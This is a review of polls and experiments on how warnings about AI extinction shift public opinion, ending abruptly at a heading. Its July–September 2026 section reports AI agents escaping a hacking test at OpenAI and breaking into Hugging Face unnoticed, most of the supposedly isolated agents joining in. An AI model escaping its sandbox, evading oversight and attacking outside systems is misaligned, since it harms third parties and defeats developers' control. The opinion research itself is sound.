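When YouGov asked people in Britain in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% chose robots or AI. The figure was 7% in February 2022 and 17% in the survey YouGov published shortly after the extinction statement of May 2023. No other cause on the list gained in those 15 months. Chance can't explain the ten-point rise, because sampling error would account for a change of only about three points even if YouGov had interviewed just 1,000 people each time.

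People ranked AI higher among dangers, but the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten. Support for government contingency plans against robots and AI rose more steeply, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Almost half of that increase came before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, so those events can't fully explain it.

The cause of the ten-point rise is unclear because ChatGPT's release and the warnings of spring 2023 both came between the two surveys. A survey in January 2023 would have helped, because people could already try ChatGPT but had not yet heard that year's warnings. The warnings would be the likelier cause if 8% had chosen AI in that survey, and ChatGPT would be if 16% had.

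### The United States from 2023 to spring 2026

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It polled a very large sample on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and a smaller one that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the result for late 2024. YouGov (2025) gives two results for 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) gives one for spring 2026.

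| When YouGov asked | People interviewed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not stated | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and the British government's AI safety summit all came between the first two polls, yet measured concern fell by three points. That is about the most that sampling error could produce, so the fall may not be real, but a substantial rise is very unlikely. The share who were not concerned at all apparently grew from 17% to 23%. Some people who heard the debate may have decided that the fear was exaggerated.

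A year later concern had fallen to 36%, and this time the drop was too large to be chance. If the warnings of 2023 had raised concern permanently, it should have stayed above its level before them, but nobody knows what that level was. The pause letter had been in the news for several days when YouGov first asked, so the letter may have pushed concern up to 46% before its effect wore off. Or the letter may have changed little, and people may have become less worried as they got used to chatbots. The warnings might even have stopped concern from falling further. None of these possibilities involves a large rise that lasted, and in April 2026 concern was still one point below its level three years earlier.

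Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives six years of answers to a broader question about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Fear of extinction declined in 2024 but this broader unease didn't, so most of it probably had other causes.

Concern about extinction rose again in the spring of 2025, from 37% in March to 43% in June. None of the best-known warnings came in those months, and several other worries grew by almost the same amount. YouGov found that the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, about dependence on technology from 45% to 50%, about lost creativity from 44% to 49%, and about less face-to-face contact from 41% to 46%. The share who expected AI to be bad for society rose from 34% in December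 2024 to 47% by June. People seem to have become more negative about AI in general, and more worried about extinction as part of that.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence came out that autumn. By the following April, concern about extinction had risen by only two points, and the share who expected AI to be bad for society was 46%. The warnings may have had an effect that faded within six months. Each poll surveyed only about 1,100 people, so the polls could also have missed a lasting rise of five points.

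### July to September 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test of their hacking ability at OpenAI. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Neither company noticed at first what the agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

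Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic in early September, and Evan Hubinger followed with an estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade was more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him.

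*Poll* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet The Blaze, presents Amodei's post as a response to the warnings from his staff. The order of events fits this account, but he might have posted anyway. The article also contrasts Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence with President Trump's refusal to consider one.

These warnings reached a large audience. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, The Straits Times reported. Some probably exaggerated, since people like to appear informed. But if opinion barely changed that month, the reason is unlikely to be that nobody had heard the news.

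### Which answers moved

Most of the polls that followed used new questions, including Politico's on whether AI could destroy humanity, so they can't show whether opinion changed. Reuters/Ipsos repeated an earlier question and found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since it began asking in March. The August poll came after the first news of the Hugging Face break-in, so the 36% may already have included people alarmed by that news alone.

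A difference of three points between two polls can easily arise by chance. Each poll questions a sample, and another sample taken on the same day would give a slightly different result. Reuters questioned 1,277 people in September. It did not give the size of August's sample, but if that was also 1,277, the margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) = 0.038

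or 3.8 points. If opinion had not changed at all, about one pair of polls in twenty would still differ by more than that. A change of three points is inside the margin, so it could be chance. August's sample would have needed about 4,800 people for the three points to reach the edge of the margin. The fact that September's figure was the highest yet adds only a little. If Reuters had asked every month from March and opinion had never moved, the newest of the seven readings would still have been the highest one time in seven.

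The warnings may still have had an effect. If they had raised the share by three points, two polls of this size would have shown a clear change only about a third of the time. Reuters would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to detect a three-point rise four times out of five.

Quinnipiac's result went slightly the other way. In the poll it released on 30 September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March, a difference Quinnipiac called "little changed". The share had risen by 11 points between April 2025, when it was 44%, and March 2026, before the hack and the September warnings. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell by only four points. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

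Neither question is a good test of how warnings about extinction affect opinion. Someone could believe Hubinger's estimate and still think that AI will do more good than harm in her daily life before any disaster. Reuters asked about AI's current impact, and a forecast about the next decade need not change her answer.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is a better test. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, compares answers with those from 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up between a quarter and a third of American adults and people in the middle did not change their minds, overall concern would have been a little over 50%, the highest in the series. Because the comparison begins in 2023, it can't show how much of the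 increase came after Coxon resigned.

YouGov's other September polls also suggest that concern is rising. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports on a poll taken for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after what it described as a week of warnings. How to interpret such a rise depends on the date of the earlier poll. A rise since late August would point to the September warnings, whereas a rise since the spring could just as well be due to the hack or to fears about jobs.

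Britain's polling series on extinction doesn't help here because YouGov asked a different question on 10 September, and the answers can't be added to the old series. YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026).

LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said they were using AI less or had stopped because of the warnings, as did about a third of 18-to-34-year-olds. Nearly all of them said they had cut down rather than stopped. But Opinium asked the question only once, and people are often wrong about why they changed a habit, or whether they changed it at all. AI companies could test the claim by checking whether British use of their products fell in September.

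No pollster seems to have published a repeat of these questions in October or November, so it is unclear whether any rise in September lasted. In the ABC poll of 9–13 October, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, but this result isn't directly comparable with September's polls because the question was different. The drop from 46% to 36% after 2023 is a reason not to assume that a September rise would last.

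### What else was changing

Even a large, lasting rise in concern would not show that the warnings caused it, because the Hugging Face break-in gave people a separate reason to worry. The break-in may also have made the researchers more believable, since a warning about AI escaping human control sounds less far-fetched a few weeks after some AI agents have escaped from a test. If so, the same warning might have had much less effect in a year without such an incident.

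Fears about jobs had been growing for longer. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. When Pew asked about the next 20 years, the increase was smaller, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it was from 61% to 73%. The share of these young adults who were more concerned than excited about AI also rose over the same two years, from 39% to 55%, while older people's general concern changed much less. This suggests that young adults have become warier more because of job prospects than because of talk of extinction.

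It is less clear whether workers have become more afraid for their own jobs. In YouGov's polls, 35% of American workers were concerned in July 2023 that AI would cost them their job or cut their hours, and 36% were concerned in April 2026 about losing their job, hours or salary. Quinnipiac asked workers whether AI might make their jobs obsolete, and found an increase from 21% to 30% in the year to March 2026. People may have become more pessimistic about the job market without feeling much more threatened themselves.

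Data centres also turned people against AI. In March, 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community. Of these opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. In September about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll reported by Common Dreams. The 39% who told Reuters that AI is having a negative impact on society may therefore include people who object to data centres and have never heard of Coxon.

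After Sanders proposed a ban and Trump rejected the idea, some voters may also have answered questions about AI according to which of them they liked. If so, a rise in concern among liberals would be partly due to politicians as well as researchers. The two influences are hard to separate because the politicians were partly reacting to the researchers.

Job fears and opposition to data centres grew over a year or more, and are unlikely to have changed much within one week in September. So they are a serious problem for comparing March with September, but a much smaller one for comparing the day before a warning with the day after.

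### What a clean test would need

A pollster could avoid many of these problems by asking a few hundred people about extinction every day. When a warning came out, the answers from just before it would serve as the baseline, so researchers wouldn't have to guess what people had thought months earlier. Daily polling would also show how long an effect lasted. If concern rose by six points and returned to normal within two weeks, polls in September and April would miss the change.

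Interviewing the same people again would make small changes easier to detect. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did this in its surveys on AI, which reached 1,330 Americans in February and March and interviewed 1,241 of them again (93%) in June and July. Suppose that between two such rounds 8% of the 1,241 came to see AI's impact as negative, and 5% stopped seeing it that way. The net rise would be three points, the same as in the Reuters polls, but the margin of error would be

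1.96 × √((0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03²) / 1,241) = 0.020

or two points. Annenberg weights its answers to match the population, which would widen the margin to about 2.6 points, but the rise would still be outside it. The margin is smaller because nobody has to allow for the second sample containing different people from the first. The drawback is that people who have already answered questions about AI may start paying more attention to news about it.

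The pollster should ask about other worries in the same poll. If concern about extinction rose by six points after a warning and concern about deepfakes rose by five, as roughly happened in the spring of 2025, most of the change would reflect a general mood. The warning would be a much better explanation if only concern about extinction rose. It would also help to ask people which warnings they had heard of and to include an invented one in the list.

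None of this would separate the effect of a warning from that of an incident in the same week, or account for people who follow AI news because they are already worried. To rule out both problems, researchers would have to choose at random who sees a warning, which they can do in an experiment but not with a story on every front page.

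## Experiments that show people a warning

### Headlines about catastrophe

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should start with similar views, and a later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the texts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested warnings about AI this way on 10,800 people.

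Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024: one with 3,000 Americans in February, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and one with 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. They also preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not later present an unexpected result as one they had predicted.

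One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with its opening lines. Another read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi based the headlines on real ones but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Across the three experiments, they asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

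The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. This is about the same as one reader in four raising their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs. Both results remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. On a ten-point scale also used in June, the rise was 0.31 points and was not significant after the correction.

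The experiments didn't measure how afraid people were, though the results are sometimes described as a rise in fear. For the capability question, people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so someone could give a high rating because AI might be able to kill everyone, without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added the separate questions on likelihood and impact. Those questions also seem imprecise, because people rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of present harms, which is surprising if they took the question literally.

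### Whether such warnings distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed the study to test the distraction hypothesis, Bender and Gebru's objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. The journal *Nature* made the same objection in a 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which argues against the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

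If the objection is right about individual readers, people who read the catastrophe headlines should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. In February they instead rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In May, however, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The May result is the study's best evidence for distraction, though after correction it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05).

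The June experiment asked the question again and found a rise of 0.11 points, with a P value of 0.45. Those two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.146, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

A fall of 0.1 points is therefore still possible, but a fall of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with the June data. The two experiments differed in that half of May's participants were British, and each May participant rated only one present harm while June's participants rated several. Even so, chance is the simplest explanation for May's fall. In both experiments, people who read about catastrophe thought present harms slightly more likely than the control group did, but these differences were also small enough to be chance.

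So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care much less about discrimination or job losses. That only partly answers the objection, because a participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of sittings. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention an open question.

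The experiments also added warnings without removing other news. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction might replace one about a biased hiring program. This can have happened on a modest scale at most, because only a small share of news articles about harm from AI mention existential risk.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. Critics say this talk has increased hype and investment and made technology executives more prominent, but they need to show that it caused these changes and that the changes distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's release may have attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about where AI was heading. The paper concedes that a warning could distract people somewhat if it is abstract, concerns only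 systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down present harms. Researchers could test that by adding a group that reads such a warning, but they would have to examine budgets and committee agendas to test the claim about institutions.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

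### Raising the stated chance of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about existential risks, tested the effect of real articles and videos. In December 2022, before most of the famous warnings about AI, it ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed and ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. Then they read an article or watched a video and answered again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants ranked AI higher than before or listed it for the first time, with results ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

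The organisation repeated the test in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven more items, and reported the results in *AI x-risk in the news*. Every item raised average concern, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the estimated chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, whereas another *Time* article raised it by about 4.

Neither round had a control group. People who have just read about AI and extinction will have AI in mind when asked to list causes of extinction, and may list it without having become more worried. The scoring made this worse by counting people who moved AI up the list as more aware but those who moved it down as unaffected. If some people change their answers at random, half of those changes will count as increased awareness.

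AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives an idea of how much people's answers shift. In the main round of this informal survey, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments and estimated again. Of these participants, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The Observatory's rule would count a fifth of participants as more aware, even though the share who raised their estimate was only 5 percentage points larger than the share who lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

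One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. It had the same heading as the others, which introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to producing music. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, but third from the top in how compelling people found it. With only about 45 people per argument, these rankings are unreliable. Still, if people can find a paragraph about music as compelling as real arguments, some of what these surveys record as persuasion is probably noise.

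In an early round with about 40 people, AI Impacts also listed counterarguments under each argument. 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it, although many of them called the argument fairly compelling. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance. This matters outside the survey because journalists who report a warning often quote a sceptic in the next paragraph.

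The Observatory's larger effect may be partly real. Its participants read full articles or watched videos, and longer articles tended to have a stronger effect. An article in *Time* also gives people more to think about than a paragraph does. But comparing the two surveys cannot show how much of the 6.8-point rise came from the articles and how much from asking people the same question again a few minutes later.

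People may also give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. A polite person might well report more concern after reading a text that had no effect on them. A pilot study by Wilson was especially open to this problem. He had 100 Americans read one of four short texts about AI risk, which took about three minutes, and asked how the reading had affected their concern. Of the 100, 79% said it had increased, and he concluded that public opinion is highly tractable. But he hadn't recorded what people thought beforehand, no group read an unrelated text, and 20 of the participants were his friends and family.

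A control group doesn't entirely remove demand effects. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read no headlines, so only the other groups had a hint of the study's purpose. People who read five alarming headlines may have guessed that the researchers expected them to be alarmed, and raised all their ratings a little. This could have exaggerated the effect on concern about existential risk and hidden a small drop in concern about AI's immediate harms. To help detect this problem, researchers could give the control group five headlines on an unrelated topic, such as electric cars, and ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was testing.

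### A talk at Harvard

Short texts may also be a poor test of arguments that take an hour to explain. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a public talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was measuring the effect of his own talk, which presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

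Before and after the event, people used their phones to estimate anonymously the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. They chose from seven ranges and had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Of these, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change. The average estimate, based on the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, in the words of the 2023 extinction statement, rose from 73% to 85%.

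The change depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject. The pattern makes sense, because people who have already heard the arguments have presumably taken them into account. The fall among self-described experts is based on only two people, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as that language models trained on human writing might be easier to align with human values.

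The results seem to conflict with Severin Field's survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. At Harvard, people who knew little about the arguments started out about as worried as everyone else, probably because they had chosen to come. Someone who knows little about AI risk and isn't worried about it is unlikely to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whereas Field emailed researchers who had shown no particular interest in the subject. Both results are consistent with the idea that learning the arguments tends to raise concern. The audience also reported their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of detailed discussion may have changed how much they thought they had known.

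If people had changed their answers at random, about as many would have moved down as up, so chance can't explain why 29 moved one way and only 6 the other. But there was no control group, so other things could have caused the change. People may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker who was in the room, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. They had also spent an hour with an audience that was already alarmed, and perhaps any serious event about AI would have made them more pessimistic. The organisers could have ruled out some of these explanations by sending a random half of the registrants to a different AI lecture and comparing the two audiences.

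It's also unclear what happened to the people who answered only once. Forty answered before the event but not after it. If their views stayed the same, the average rise among everyone who answered beforehand was

6.4 × 89 / 129 = 4.4 percentage points

It would be smaller still if some of them left early because they found the argument unconvincing.

The audience was also very different from the public. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was 40–60%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey that the question came from. The instruction to assume little interference probably accounts for part of that gap. 93% of the audience already agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. A sceptical audience might have been harder to persuade, or it might have moved further because people who start at 5% have more room to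 move up.

The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had changed their beliefs based on what they heard. But a one-hour talk by an eloquent speaker would probably have the same effect on newcomers even if his argument were wrong.

### Fear, hope and the wish to act

People may raise their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction without changing what they want done about it. A master's student at Oxford tested for both changes in a randomised experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read a frightening article about misuse of AI and loss of control, a second read a hopeful version that highlighted promising efforts to reduce the risks, a third read a mixture of the two, and a control group read none of them.

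The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. After reading the frightening article, 9% of people gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The frightening article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. Readers found the hopeful article more credible than the frightening one, and people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. These findings may explain why the hopeful article raised support for a regulator despite raising perceived risk the least. The articles had fairly small effects on whether people intended to read more or talk to others about AI risk.

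The student wrote only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the differences, and admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, of all the texts in these experiments, the hopeful article comes closest to testing the reassurance effect. Its readers were less worried than people who read the frightening version but more worried than people who read nothing. Hearing about efforts to reduce the risk apparently made the warning less worrying but didn't cancel its effect. An article that described only those efforts might have a different effect.

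*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score.

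Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that it isn't an effective theme for engaging the public. They want to build pressure for regulation by starting with harms people can relate to, and hope that measures such as safety testing and independent audits would later protect against catastrophe as well.

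Everyone in the study saw a message, so the test can only compare the six themes with each other. Even the lowest-ranked theme may have made people more willing to act. Each theme was also judged on only three sentences, and a single one about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although they describe a catastrophic risk. The poor result may therefore be specific to extinction, or to these descriptions of it, rather than true of catastrophic risks generally.

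Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the weakness: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that no experiment has directly shown that these mechanisms apply to AI. A study led by Tabi Ward, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, gives some indirect support for the third. The researchers had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about harm from AI, and measured their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it significantly more than versions that described the same harm with statistics, and readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was a fictional case of catastrophic misuse, in which a person is poisoned by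 a nerve agent that AI had designed. Extinction is harder to describe through an individual victim because it hasn't happened and would kill billions of people.

A real incident can partly make up for this. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) ran two rounds of focus groups that summer. Participants in the first round tended to dismiss future dangers as conjecture. The second round replaced references to Musk, Altman and Amodei with a plain account of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, and participants were much easier to persuade. Most had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Because the script dropped the executives and added the incident at the same time, the comparison can't show which change mattered more.

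Extinction did poorly in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, but that is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's survey *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, in which "replacement" and "extinction" were among the top reasons people gave for not building advanced AI. Agreeing with a reason is easier than acting on it. A father might read an article about superintelligence, raise his estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 20%, and do nothing because he can't think of anything that would help. The next day he might read that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide and write to his representative, because he has a daughter of the same age and knows what he wants the company to change. Both articles affected him, but a survey would record only the first effect if it asked about probability and only the second if it asked about action.

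None of these results shows that people took any action. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which would have been the closest measure of action, but their article concentrates on the ratings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial in March 2026 that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. Neither concern nor stated willingness guarantees action. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

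Message testing has also drawn criticism on principle. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* is respectful towards people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations surveying the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. Whether a message persuades people doesn't show whether it is true or important. If campaigners followed the tests and talked mainly about jobs and children, public worry about AI could grow while people heard less about catastrophe.

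### From one article to ordinary news

Every study described here that reported results measured people's answers within minutes or hours of the warning. The Existential Risk Observatory did not check how long the effect lasted, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If that applies to AI, 3.4 points of the 6.8-point effect it measured would remain. If half of the effect disappeared every week instead, less than half a point would be left after a month. Researchers could find out by asking the same people again after a week, a month and six months. They would also need to ask a control group, to account for changes caused by the news.

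Ordinary news could have a larger effect than one article, because people may hear a warning many times from different sources and discuss it with friends. But most people don't read any given article. If one adult in ten read an article that raised readers' estimates by 6.8 points, the national average would rise by about 0.7 points, too little for a normal poll to detect. This is one reason warnings can raise concern in experiments while polls barely move after a famous open letter. People who see the headline can also skip the story, and those who read it may see a rebuttal the same day.

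The Observatory's two survey rounds allow a rough comparison between news coverage and an article read for a survey. Before reading anything, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, and 12.3% did in April 2023, after ChatGPT's first months and the pause letter. Part of this five-point increase may be due to the first round including Dutch participants, since the second did not. Even so, four months of heavy news coverage had a much smaller effect than reading a single article for the survey, after which 40% of participants on average ranked AI higher or named it for the first time.

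Google search data suggest the same thing. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but stayed very low overall and hardly changed in response to the British government's summit that November. News of a teenager's suicide in August 2025 led to far more searches about AI and suicide. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are an imperfect measure of interest. However, people make them without being prompted by a researcher.

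Prolific's participants are more liberal and better educated than the American public, and they read carefully because they are paid to. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology, but weighting can't correct for the closer attention of paid readers. A field experiment would avoid this problem by showing randomly chosen people a real warning where they normally get their news. One such experiment tested messages about geoengineering on Facebook, but nobody seems to have published one on warnings about AI catastrophe.

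## Who gives the warning: expert agreement, trust and party

Few people can judge for themselves whether a superhuman machine would escape human control, but they can ask how many experts agree and whether the person giving the warning has something to gain. Most experiments on AI warnings have varied the message rather than its apparent source, so the best evidence on the effect of expert agreement comes from research on climate change.

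### The gateway belief model

Perceived expert agreement is the share of experts a person believes accept a claim. The gateway belief model describes how it might affect support for a policy. Suppose a woman guesses that two thirds of climate scientists think people are causing climate change, then reads that 97% do. According to the model, she raises her estimate, which makes her more certain that climate change is happening and that people cause it. She therefore worries more, and only then becomes more supportive of action. Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because the message influences everything else through it.

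van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups read the 97% figure in different forms, such as a plain sentence or a pie chart, and an eleventh group did not read it. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group. The researchers then calculated how strongly a change in one answer predicted a change in the next:

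| A one-point rise in | Belief that it is happening | Belief that people cause it | Worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.07 | |
| Belief that it is happening | | | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Belief that people cause it | | | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Worry | | | | +0.19 |

Multiplying along the paths shows how large an effect the model implies. For worry it is

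12.8 × (0.07 + 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13) = 1.25 points

and for support it is

12.8 × (0.12 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.08) + 1.25 × 0.19 = 0.51 points.

So even if every link is causal, reading the message once raises support for action by about half a point out of 100.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) that the experiment had not shown the later links. The published averages for belief, worry and support combined people who had read the message with people who hadn't. When Kahan separated the two groups, their views on climate change were much the same, even though the control group had read only about Angelina Jolie's surgery and a *Star Wars* cartoon. The groups differed by 1.3 points on belief that climate change is happening and by 2.5 points on both worry and support, and all of these differences were small enough to be chance. Kahan argued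 that the original analysis did not show this because its statistical model measured the message's effect only on perceived agreement. The other links were correlations, which the random assignment did not test.

His reanalysis doesn't show that the effect is zero, either. The control group had only about 100 people, and his figures for support imply a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the experiment was too small to detect an effect of half a point. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden and his colleagues replied that the message had directly influenced key beliefs, and that its effect on support was indirect, as they had predicted. They also repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans in *The Gateway Belief Model* and again found evidence of the indirect effect.

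The broadest test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), showed the 97% message to some of its 10,527 volunteers and compared them with a control group. Perceived agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations, beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, and worry by 0.05, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate experts consider the situation a crisis made no difference, which suggests that telling the public experts are alarmed may do little to alarm them.

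The volunteers were unusually well educated (68% had a degree), but the pattern matches earlier studies. When people are told that experts agree, their view of what experts believe reliably changes, but their own worry changes only slightly. The effect may also be temporary. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message made Americans more certain that people cause climate change, but no more supportive of policies to limit it. Six months later, the effect on their beliefs had gone.

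### When experts disagree

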